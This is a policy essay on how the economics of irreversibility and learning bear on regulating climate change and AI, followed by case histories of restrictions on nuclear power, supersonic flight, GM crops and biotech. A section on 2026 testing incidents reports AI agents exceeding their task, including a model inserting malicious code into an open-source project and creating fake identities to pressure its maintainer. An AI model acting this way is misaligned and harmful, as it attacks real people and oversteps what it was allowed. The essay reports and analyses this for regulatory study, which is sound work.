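
Clean energy has become cheaper partly because people use it. Under a rule of thumb called Swanson's law, the price of solar panels falls by 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings would cut it to about a tenth. Economists who favour a slow start to cutting emissions often expect technology to make later cuts cheaper. That is a reason to wait if prices fall as time passes, but if they fall because people buy the equipment, some people have to buy it before it gets cheaper. Even then, the cheapest plan may be to buy enough to bring prices down and leave the largest cuts until afterwards.

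Estimates of the total cost are less certain. Fisher and Le put the cost of limiting further warming to about 2°C at 1 to 2 per cent of world output. They also reproduce median estimates for a similar target from the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. These rise from 0.6 per cent of output in 2030 to 1.7 per cent in 2050 and 3.8 per cent in 2100.

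Scientists have learned more slowly than a policy of waiting would require. An important unknown is how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, notes that uncertainty about this figure grew between the IPCC's 2007 and 2014 reports. The 2014 report gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which the IPCC narrowed to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. A government that decided in 1996 to wait for a narrower range would have waited 25 years while its emissions continued.

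Evidence of possible tipping points has strengthened the case for acting early. Fisher and Le cite the discovery that a formerly stable part of the Greenland ice sheet was melting rapidly, and report that economists who add tipping points to their climate models generally find that governments should cut emissions sooner and further. A tipping point undermines the assumption behind Pindyck's $21 threshold, because one more ton may take away a choice that a later government would have wanted. But nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are, and Pindyck warned in 2006 that this ignorance could be critical to the timing of policy.

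The harm from warming remains the largest unknown. Most climate-economy models use equations to turn temperature into lost output, and Pindyck (2020) calls these equations "essentially just arbitrary functions". In an example with invented numbers, he supposes that a country can spend 6 per cent of its output now to cut emissions by 80 per cent. It will have the same choice in 40 years, by which time it will know whether the gas is harmful. If half the gas disappears over those 40 years, early cuts reduce the expected loss by 4.5 per cent of output, so it is better to wait. If none disappears, they reduce it by 7.5 per cent, so it is better to act now.

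The early cuts become worthwhile because lasting gas does more expected harm, as in Pindyck's 1998 model. Option value is not needed to explain the change, since with the same numbers the decision changes in the same way even if the country learns nothing in the 40 years. Pindyck, however, presents the change as one irreversibility outweighing the other.

Pindyck's stronger argument for early action is insurance. Suppose that 2°C of warming would cost 4 per cent of output and 8°C would cost 40 per cent. A one-in-four chance of 8°C, with no warming otherwise, has the same average warming as a certain 2°C, but its expected cost is 10 per cent of output. Early emissions cuts that make the worst outcome less likely are therefore valuable even if nobody learns anything by waiting. They are worth more still if people dislike risk, and Pindyck reports that financial data suggest a relative risk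 aversion of 2 to 5 for society as a whole. In Gollier, Jullien and Treich's model, any value above 1 makes the prospect of better science a reason to delay prevention. A strong dislike of risk can therefore support early cuts as insurance while weakening the argument that governments should make them because they expect to learn more. Pindyck concluded that nobody knows which irreversibility dominates in climate policy, but that the value of insurance is a reason not to wait.

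## Do the climate results carry over to AI?

The insurance argument carries over to AI most easily, because it holds even if the chance of a very bad outcome is small. The results about when to act carry over less well, because climate economists derived them for a gas that builds up over decades and that scientists can study regardless of how much people emit. AI changes within months, and some of its harms may appear only once people use it. The damage from AI also may not build up smoothly, and if one country stops developing it, a rival may continue.

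### What changes in the mathematics

In one version of his model, Pindyck gave the government two chances to act, ten years apart. In AI, a judgement can go out of date much sooner. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was still giving some of them open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. In the version of Pindyck's model where the government can act on any day, the threshold for acting rises when the harm changes faster, which favours waiting. But if a legislature needs two years to pass a rule, waiting means accepting whatever happens in those two years.

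Rivals matter in climate policy too, but a country that emits one ton less of carbon dioxide still reduces warming a little, whatever the others do. A dangerous AI system may do the same damage whoever builds it. In the earlier example of the invented technology, a ban prevented 30 of expected harm in the first period and gave up 28 of benefit. Suppose a rival deploys the technology regardless, and a share *s* of the harm reaches the country despite its ban. The ban then prevents only 30(1 − *s*). If both choices are reversible, the ban stops being worthwhile once *s* passes 7 per cent. If deployment is permanent but the ban is reversible, the ban remains worthwhile until *s* reaches 53 per cent. The country may also learn from the rival's experience whether the technology is harmful, which gives it less reason to find out for itself.

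Pindyck's threshold also assumes that damage never jumps. But an AI system may do no visible damage for years and then a great deal at once, as can happen when the climate passes a tipping point. Officials who wait for the damage to worsen gradually may therefore get no warning.

### If people learn by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the risk of a sudden disaster. Each sector of an economy decides when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can never switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

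People in this model learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and they learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In a simplified form, which assumes that the technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

*Qₙ* − *Qₒ* > *μλη* [*Qₒ*/(*ρ* − *gₒ*) + (*δ* − 1)*Qₙ*/(*ρ* − *gₙ*)].

The left side is the extra output from switching this year, where *Qₙ* and *Qₒ* are the qualities of the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss. Here *μ* is the probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector would be stuck. The bracket adds up what a stuck sector loses in all later years, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.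 That damage is *δ* times the new technology's output. Future losses are discounted at rate *ρ*, but they grow with the old and new technologies, at rates *gₒ* and *gₙ*.

Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster may deserve slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. They compare new technologies that grow at 2.6 and 3.8 per cent, with the old technology growing at 2 per cent and a discount rate of 4 per cent. They also assume that the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it.

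In year 30, a sector where the damage would be twice the new technology's output should switch if that technology is the slower-growing one, but wait if it is the faster-growing one. Measured against a year's output from the old technology, switching brings a gain of 0.20 and an expected loss of 0.18 in the slower case, and a gain of 0.72 and an expected loss of 1.20 in the faster case. The loss rises more than the gain because a stuck sector suffers damage that grows almost as fast as people discount it. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

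Acemoglu and Lensman find that when damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors, full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. Under their condition, adoption of the faster-growing one should start earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because its benefits appear sooner. Its adoption falls behind after about two decades, when the sectors yet to adopt it are those where a disaster would do the most damage.

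The result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5 per cent, with nothing else changed, the faster-growing technology should reach full adoption in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36, so the paradox disappears. The version that Acemoglu and Lensman published in 2024 also requires the damage to be large. Their model therefore gives a reason why rapid progress might justify more caution, but it cannot establish how many years to delay the adoption of AI. It also excludes any technology whose growth rate exceeds the discount rate.

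Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax on each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can also be better than leaving firms unregulated.

### If people learn by using the technology

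*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning. In its model, people discover a harm only if some of them use the technology, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. If a fifth of the economy uses a harmful system, people have a one-in-five chance of discovering the harm before the next decision.

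Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and does harm of 3 if the technology is harmful. There is a 0.3 probability that it is harmful. A benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of the same benefit in the first. If a share *x* of the economy adopts in the first period, the expected net benefit in that period is *x*(1 − 0.3 × 3), or 0.1*x*.

In the second period, the regulator allows full adoption unless harm has come to light. With probability 1 − 0.3*x* no harm has appeared, and the country gains 1. But with probability 0.3(1 − *x*) the technology is harmful and nobody has noticed, which costs 3. The average is (1 − 0.3*x*) − 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.6*x*. After discounting, the two periods together are worth

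0.1*x* + 0.9(0.1 + 0.6*x*) = 0.09 + 0.64*x*.

This is the whole calculation if people can stop using the technology once they know it is harmful. The value rises with every increase in *x*, so the regulator should allow full adoption at once, which is worth 0.73. If nobody can stop, there is a further loss. With probability 0.3*x* the harm comes to light, and the share *x* that has adopted goes on losing 2 per unit, the harm of 3 less the benefit of 1. After discounting, this costs 0.54*x*², and the total becomes

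0.09 + 0.64*x* − 0.54*x*².

The value is highest where 0.64 = 1.08*x*, so the regulator should allow about 59 per cent of the economy to adopt, which is worth 0.28. (A formula printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives 77 per cent, but it does not follow from his objective.)

The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for these numbers and for a slightly more dangerous technology, with a 36 per cent chance of harm. Where people learn by waiting, if the technology is harmful, laboratory tests are assumed to have an even chance of revealing it during the first period.

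| How people learn | 30% chance of harm, reversible | 30% chance of harm, irreversible | 36% chance of harm, reversible | 36% chance of harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By waiting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By using the technology | 100% | 59% | 100% | 44% |

At a 36 per cent chance of harm, the expected harm of 1.08 exceeds the benefit, so a regulator who could learn nothing more would allow no adoption. If people learn only by using the technology, the regulator should allow some adoption even though nobody can undo it, because a period without visible harm would justify wider adoption. When adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 49 per cent chance of harm. The manuscript's formula for this limit also contains a slip and gives 90 per cent. Gans's published 2025 version also concludes that learning by doing usually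 favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

The case for wide early use depends heavily on the assumption that a small trial reveals little. If a trial covering 10 per cent of the economy were certain to expose any harm, the regulator in the irreversible case should stop at 10 per cent and wait for the result. That plan would be worth 0.59, about twice as much as adopting 59 per cent under Gans's assumption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a policy of this kind, in which the regulator either releases a system at once or tries it in a sandbox before deciding whether to release or withdraw it.

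Good laboratory tests can also make early use unnecessary. If adoption is irreversible and the technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, waiting for laboratory results is worth more than learning by use when the laboratory has a better than 35 per cent chance of exposing a harmful technology. Gans accepts that laboratory tests can work well, as they do for medicines, but expects them to miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI may at first discourage students by making their work harder to assess but later help them by offering personal tuition, so a short trial could find the harm and miss the benefit.

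### A speed limit

Governments probably learn about AI both from scaling it up and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in a model where a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or takes an outsized share of the gains.

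They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes without paying a tax. The regulator raises the cap for the next period if the news is good and leaves it unchanged if the news is bad.

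In the irreversible case of Gans's example, the cap would be 59 per cent in the first period. It would then rise to 100 per cent if no harm appeared and stay at 59 per cent if harm did. A firm that bore only two-thirds of the harm would want full adoption at once, so the cap would hold it back. A firm that had privately found a serious fault might stop well below 59 per cent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The regulator does not know what private information the firm has or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Whatever the answers, society can expect to do at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator does not. The guarantee also holds when the firm goes slower than the cap. A firm that stands to gain more, or lose less,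 than society goes slower only when it has a strong reason to, and society then has an even stronger reason to go slower.

This guarantee holds only on average, so a disaster is still possible. It also depends on the regulator having reasonable beliefs about how likely and how large the harm is. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the cap will be too high or too low.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that a plain cap is the only rule with the same guarantee that the regulator would keep to if nothing forced it to, provided that the technology has a finite number of levels. Any rule with that guarantee must impose the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net charge, so the rules can differ only in the payments they make along the way, such as a subsidy that grows as the firm approaches the cap. Once the firm has started, the regulator would want to cancel that subsidy, because if the firm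 then stopped early, its reason for stopping would also benefit society, and the subsidy would only have pushed it to continue. A plain cap promises no such payments, so the regulator never has a reason to go back on it.

The speed limit can also account for the time people need to develop safeguards. If they can make a dangerous technology safe, but less easily once it has spread widely, waiting reduces the harm as well as revealing it. The speed limit will then usually be lower at first, and the two results still hold.

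In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the request now looks premature, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That is some evidence that the danger was lower than the signatories feared. It doesn't show that a pause would have been unreasonable in 2023, since in Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model the cap depends on what the regulator knows at the time. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before AISI's incident.

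### How testers found dangerous behaviour in 2026

AISI had challenged AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, as a test of their cybersecurity skills. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They discovered that agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

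Agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Those figures do not measure how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge legitimately.

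AISI learned about the behaviour by running the model, as Gans would predict, but it needed only 122 runs. A small trial can evidently reveal much more about this sort of misbehaviour than his assumption allows. The trial still put outsiders at risk, because the agents were on the open internet and AISI had no monitoring designed to stop them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes a similar case in October, when agents in an outside evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff.

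Testers could then study the behaviour without involving real people. In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the project. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

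UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in simulations before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Such testing is close to what Gans calls "lab learning", since nobody outside the test had to use the model or suffer an attack. But AISI designed the test after learning from real incidents what to look for. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this dependence, in which experience with a technology changes what later tests can reveal.

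Simulations may still miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also discusses how hard it is to build evaluations that predict what a model will do in the real world.

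Failures can go unnoticed for months, which is a problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that every quiet year is reassuring. One of those four cases took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If people would notice only half of all disasters, 20 years without a report would reduce that chance only to about 15 per cent. People would be unlikely to miss a major catastrophe, but they could more easily overlook the smaller failures that might give warning of one.

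These incidents all happened during tests, so they are poor evidence about harms that come from millions of people using a system. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. A trial in a few kitchens would not have revealed that damage. Where a harm depends on scale or takes years to appear, officials have to observe the technology in use over time. A short trial before release is a much better way to find out whether an AI agent will attack strangers than whether chatbots will make students learn less.

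### What if the limit cannot be raised?

All three models make deployment hard or impossible to undo but let regulators loosen a restriction whenever the evidence supports it, so they cover only half of the problem. Acemoglu and Lensman's sectors can adopt the technology at any time once the risk has fallen far enough. Gans's regulator can go from 59 per cent to full adoption in one step. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator would want to keep adjusting the cap as planned, but an agency, a court or an established firm might prevent it. None of the models includes a rival that might use a delay in deployment to pull ahead.

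Gans's example shows how much it could matter if limits on AI are hard to lift. Suppose again that the chance of harm is 30 per cent, that people learn by use and that nobody can undo adoption, but that the first-period limit may also stay in force even when no harm has appeared. If the chance of that is 25 per cent, the best initial limit rises from 59 to about 65 per cent of the economy. If it is 70 per cent or more, the regulator should allow full adoption from the start, because it is unlikely to be able to lift a limit later.

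## Has regulation ever stalled a technology for good?

The best initial limit in Gans's example depends on how likely the limit is to stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it. Nobody can yet measure this for AI, because the rules are too new. But governments have restricted other technologies for decades, and some of those restrictions have ended. To judge how much damage a rule did, it helps to know what it forbade, how long it lasted, what else held the technology back, and what people had lost by the time officials relaxed it.

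| Technology | What the rule forbade | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Building or running a reactor without a federal licence, under safety standards that grew much stricter in the 1970s and 1980s | Still in force, with a simpler licensing route since 1989 |
| Supersonic flight over US land | Civil flight faster than sound, except on specially authorised flights | Since 1973; regulators proposed repeal in July 2026 |
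| Genetically modified crops in the European Union (EU) | Growing or selling such crops without official approval | Since 1990, with no new approvals from late 1998 to 2004 |
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments altogether, and others outside specially contained laboratories | A moratorium from July 1974 to February 1975, then guidelines that officials had largely relaxed by the early 1980s |
| Embryonic stem cells in the United States | Spending federal money on cell lines created after 9 August 2001 | Until March 2009 |

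### Nuclear power in the United States

No federal law has banned civil nuclear power in the United States, but a utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor. The NRC repeatedly tightened its safety standards after its creation in 1975, sometimes while a plant was half built. Utilities almost stopped ordering new reactors in the same period. Many people blame the standards, or the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led the NRC to add more standards.

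The collapse in nuclear construction began well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report on 1974, when utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in six months because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity. The deferrals covered 70 reactor contracts, and utilities cancelled nine units outright. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* disputes a newspaper article that blamed the accident and the anti-nuclear movement, and points out that the movement also began before the accident.

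In 1989, GAO, the auditing office of Congress, listed several causes of nuclear power's decline. The 1973 oil embargo and the recession after it raised inflation and interest rates and lowered forecasts of electricity demand. New Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules followed, and then the Three Mile Island accident strengthened public opposition. High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than most other power plants because a utility pays for nearly the whole plant before it sells any power. When a consortium dropped four planned reactors in 1980, it cited regulatory uncertainty, but The Christian Science Monitor's *The day four nuclear plants weren't built* reported that weak demand was another key reason.

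It is harder to say how much regulation added to the cost of the plants that utilities did build. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the cost of a plant rose by 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 per cent, and the rest came from more expensive loans, longer schedules and safety requirements. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used five decades of data and a model that builds up the cost of a plant from its parts, and found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that.

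Those figures do not isolate regulation, because a rule can also raise soft costs. If a new standard arrives during construction, engineers must redraw plans and crews must redo finished work. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes such rework and concludes that regulation is hard to separate from bad management and design. It also notes that some standards answered real accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation did drive up costs, and notes that many supporters of nuclear power deny this while many opponents agree with it.

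Regulation alone cannot explain why some nuclear plants failed and others did well under the same rules. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1984 that one reactor in Washington state was 60 per cent complete and indefinitely deferred after its owners had spent $2.1 billion. Other plants were producing reliable, cheap electricity. Even so, no utility at the time would seriously consider ordering a new plant.

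In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed one cause of delay by letting utilities get a single licence to build and operate a reactor of an approved design before construction began. The first such licence went to the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. Power Magazine lists the site among abandoned projects because Georgia Power cancelled two reactors there in 1974, citing public opposition and changes in regulation. The revived project's two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate.

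By then the industry had lost much of its ability to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected. Welders, engineers and suppliers had moved to other work during three decades without orders, and changing the licence did not bring them back. They would probably have left whether regulation, interest rates or weak demand had stopped the orders. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that a long halt does lasting damage, but weaker evidence that regulation caused the halt. The technology also did not disappear, since reactors from the earlier period still supply almost a fifth of American electricity.

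### Supersonic flight over American land

The 1973 rule on supersonic flight forbade the activity itself, so its effect should be easier to see. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorisation. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the rule to sonic booms, which had provoked a public backlash during test flights in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers could not identify a level of boom that people would accept. The FAA said at the time that later aircraft might fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

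The United States had already given up its own supersonic airliner. The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the project since 1963, according to *Advice and Dissent* (2019), before the public came to see it as a waste of money as well as a nuisance. The project ended in March 1971 with votes of 215 to 204 in the House of Representatives and 51 to 46 in the Senate, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet*. Boeing had also abandoned its original design because the plane would have been too heavy to carry a profitable load.

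Early in 1973, shortly before the ban, Pan Am and TWA turned down Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* describes the calculation. Concorde would cost $46 million with spare parts and carry at most 128 passengers, while a Boeing 747 cost $25 million and carried 375. Pan Am expected Concorde to use two to three times as much fuel per passenger and to need fares up to 20 per cent above first class. The airlines may also have expected the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970. But Concorde also struggled on ocean routes, where it could fly at full speed. Only the state-owned airlines of Britain and France bought it, and it stopped flying in 2003.

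The ban may have mattered more for supersonic business jets, which nobody built. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that supersonic travel would naturally have started with business jets, because they are small and their buyers will pay to save time. Business jets fly 75 per cent of their miles over land, so the ban ruined the market for supersonic ones. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner and has an interest in the argument, but its point about routes is strong. Concorde's failure is therefore a poor guide to what companies would have made without the ban, though this doesn't prove that supersonic business jets would have succeeded.

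In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Lead the World* (2025) blamed "decades of stifling regulations" for the lack of progress. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* notes, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The House had already passed a bill to force repeal, and a Senate committee approved its own version later in July. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for final rules. If the FAA meets that target, repeal will have taken about two years, even with the support of the president and many members of both parties.

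The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom, whose pressure at the ground could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. In the right weather, a pilot can meet this limit by choosing a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom upwards, as Boom Supersonic did in a test in February 2025. NASA is trying another approach with the X-59, a plane shaped to soften the boom to a thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic*). The proposed rule would still ban civil flights whose thump exceeds the new limit.

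The FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify an aircraft under this rule alone, because it still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing. It asked for information on such limits in 1986, proposed some in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 for lack of research. It proposed new limits in 2020 but never made them final. The United States can still build supersonic aircraft, since its air force has flown them throughout. But it may have lost fifty years of commercial experience, and nobody knows how much that would have been worth.

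### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments restricted genetically modified (GM) crops by withholding approval, which EU law has required since 1990. They approved no new crops from late 1998 to 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. By then the EU had resumed approving imports, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, but growing GM crops in Europe remained rare. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation without proving that a crop was dangerous, and more than half did so. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and most of it grows in Spain.

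Consumers, as well as regulators, were hostile to GM food. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products in the late 1990s, soon after the mad cow crisis had damaged trust in official assurances about food. The first GM crops were also designed mainly for large American farms, and the maize helps only where a particular pest is common. Under a more permissive law, European farmers might therefore have planted somewhat more GM crops, but not nearly as widely as American farmers.

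The German firm BASF waited more than 13 years for European Union permission to grow a potato with altered starch, which it received in 2010. Two years later it gave up selling GM crops in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. European universities kept their plant scientists, but slow approvals seem to have given firms less reason to turn their research into seeds for European fields.

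The EU's GM law also came to cover a technology that did not exist when legislators wrote it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law applied to plants made by gene editing, which can change a few letters of DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for these plants in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. The deal exempts plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, though companies must still label the seeds. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide do not qualify, and the original law still applies to older GM crops.

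### Two restrictions that ended

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to join them in stopping certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they knew more about the risk. They worried, for example, about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. In February 1975, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines the following year.

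The guidelines affected who succeeded. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. Its rival Genentech, a new company, avoided the strictest requirements by using synthetic DNA, and produced human insulin first. American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria as a medicine in 1982. Researchers studying tumour viruses waited longer than others, but by the early 1980s most routine experiments no longer needed approval in advance, and the field had lost a few years at most.

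Over this period, scientists learned that the laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the gut and that work in contained laboratories produced none of the feared accidents. The NIH could respond by revising its own guidelines. Congress had considered bills in 1977 to write controls into law but passed none, so no legislature had to vote to loosen the controls.

The limits on stem cell research also fell short of a ban. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. These cells can grow into any tissue, but researchers had to destroy an embryo to create a line. Scientists could still use private or state money, and California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, but Congress has kept a separate ban on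 using federal money to destroy embryos, renewing it every year since 1996.

In a 2012 study that Gans cites, the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect of this restriction by comparing American publications on these cells with the number expected from trends elsewhere. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent short, mainly between 2001 and 2003. It recovered years before the restriction ended, because researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners found ways to continue. Scientists without these advantages recovered less. The field as a whole kept its skills, and by 2007 researchers could also make similar cells from ordinary skin.

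Legal risk can have an effect of about the same size without any restriction. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent when product liability seemed likely to expand. In 1998 Congress shielded companies that supply materials for implants from most liability claims, but the 35 per cent figure does not show whether patenting later recovered. The stem cell study followed researchers for long enough to see a recovery. A field may be able to make up the work lost to a shock of this size if it lasts two years, but after twenty years many of the people who could have done so will have left.

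### Why some restrictions outlast their reasons

Officials have an incentive to leave a strict rule alone. They may be blamed if a reactor leaks after they loosen a standard, whereas few people notice a reactor that nobody built. The FAA was also constrained by federal law, which requires it to protect the public from sonic booms. It could not lift the ban without choosing a limit to replace it, and there was no agreed limit. The ban helped prolong the ignorance that had justified it, because companies had little reason to pay for research that might have supplied a limit while the ban denied them a market.

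People may also come to earn their living from a rule, by preparing applications or running the required tests, and established firms may value it as a barrier to newcomers. European organic growers and food companies sell products on the promise that they contain nothing genetically modified, and some opposed relaxing the law. Boom Supersonic believes the 1973 ban was also meant to protect established firms, in this case American manufacturers facing competition from Concorde. It argues that the FAA would have limited noise instead of speed if noise had been the concern. The FAA's explanation, that nobody then knew what noise limit to set or how to enforce it, is at least as plausible.

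Lost skills do more lasting damage than lobbying. A legislature can repeal a licensing requirement quickly, but a country needs years to train nuclear welders and persuade suppliers to reopen their factories. The loss also makes the restriction look wiser than it was. When the first new plants run late and cost too much, opponents can say that the technology never worked, even though part of the cost comes from the years when nobody built any.

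Fear can keep a restriction in place after the evidence has changed, especially if there has been an accident that people can picture. Recombinant DNA caused alarm in the 1970s, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard for several months. No accident followed, and patients with diabetes soon had a reason to favour the technology because it could be used to make insulin. European shoppers had less to gain from the first GM crops, which mostly saved farmers money.

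The restrictions that ended had let researchers continue in some form, so the field kept its skills and went on producing evidence. A single office could also change those restrictions. This suggests that it matters whether an AI rule would halt a whole activity or only change how people do it. A requirement to test models in secure conditions is more like the recombinant DNA guidelines than the supersonic ban. A long pause in training frontier models would be more like the gap in reactor building, although AI researchers could work on other kinds of AI during the pause and might keep more of their skills.

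### Forgotten repeals and missing inventions

These cases are famous, so they cannot show how often restrictions last. People who write about regulation pick technologies that visibly stalled, and people have little reason to remember a rule that officials lifted after three years. Suppose governments impose 100 restrictions, of which 10 stall a technology for decades and 90 end quickly. If people remember 9 of the lasting restrictions and 6 of the others, 60 per cent of the restrictions they remember were lasting, compared with 10 per cent of all restrictions.

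A regulator who used famous cases to estimate how likely a limit is to stay in force could permit much more early use of a technology than the true odds justify. In one version of Gans's example, if the initial limit has a 10 per cent chance of staying in force, it is best to let about 61 per cent of the economy adopt the technology at first. If the chance is 60 per cent, the best initial limit rises to about 86 per cent of the economy.

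There is also a bias in the other direction. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* that strict rules could undermine the AI industry "before it has a chance to develop". When a technology is stopped that early, there are no abandoned factories as evidence, and few people know what they missed. Supersonic business jets may be an example, and they are easy to name only because engineers had already drawn them. Historians can't reliably count the forgotten repeals or the missing inventions, so the share of restrictions that stall a technology remains unknown.

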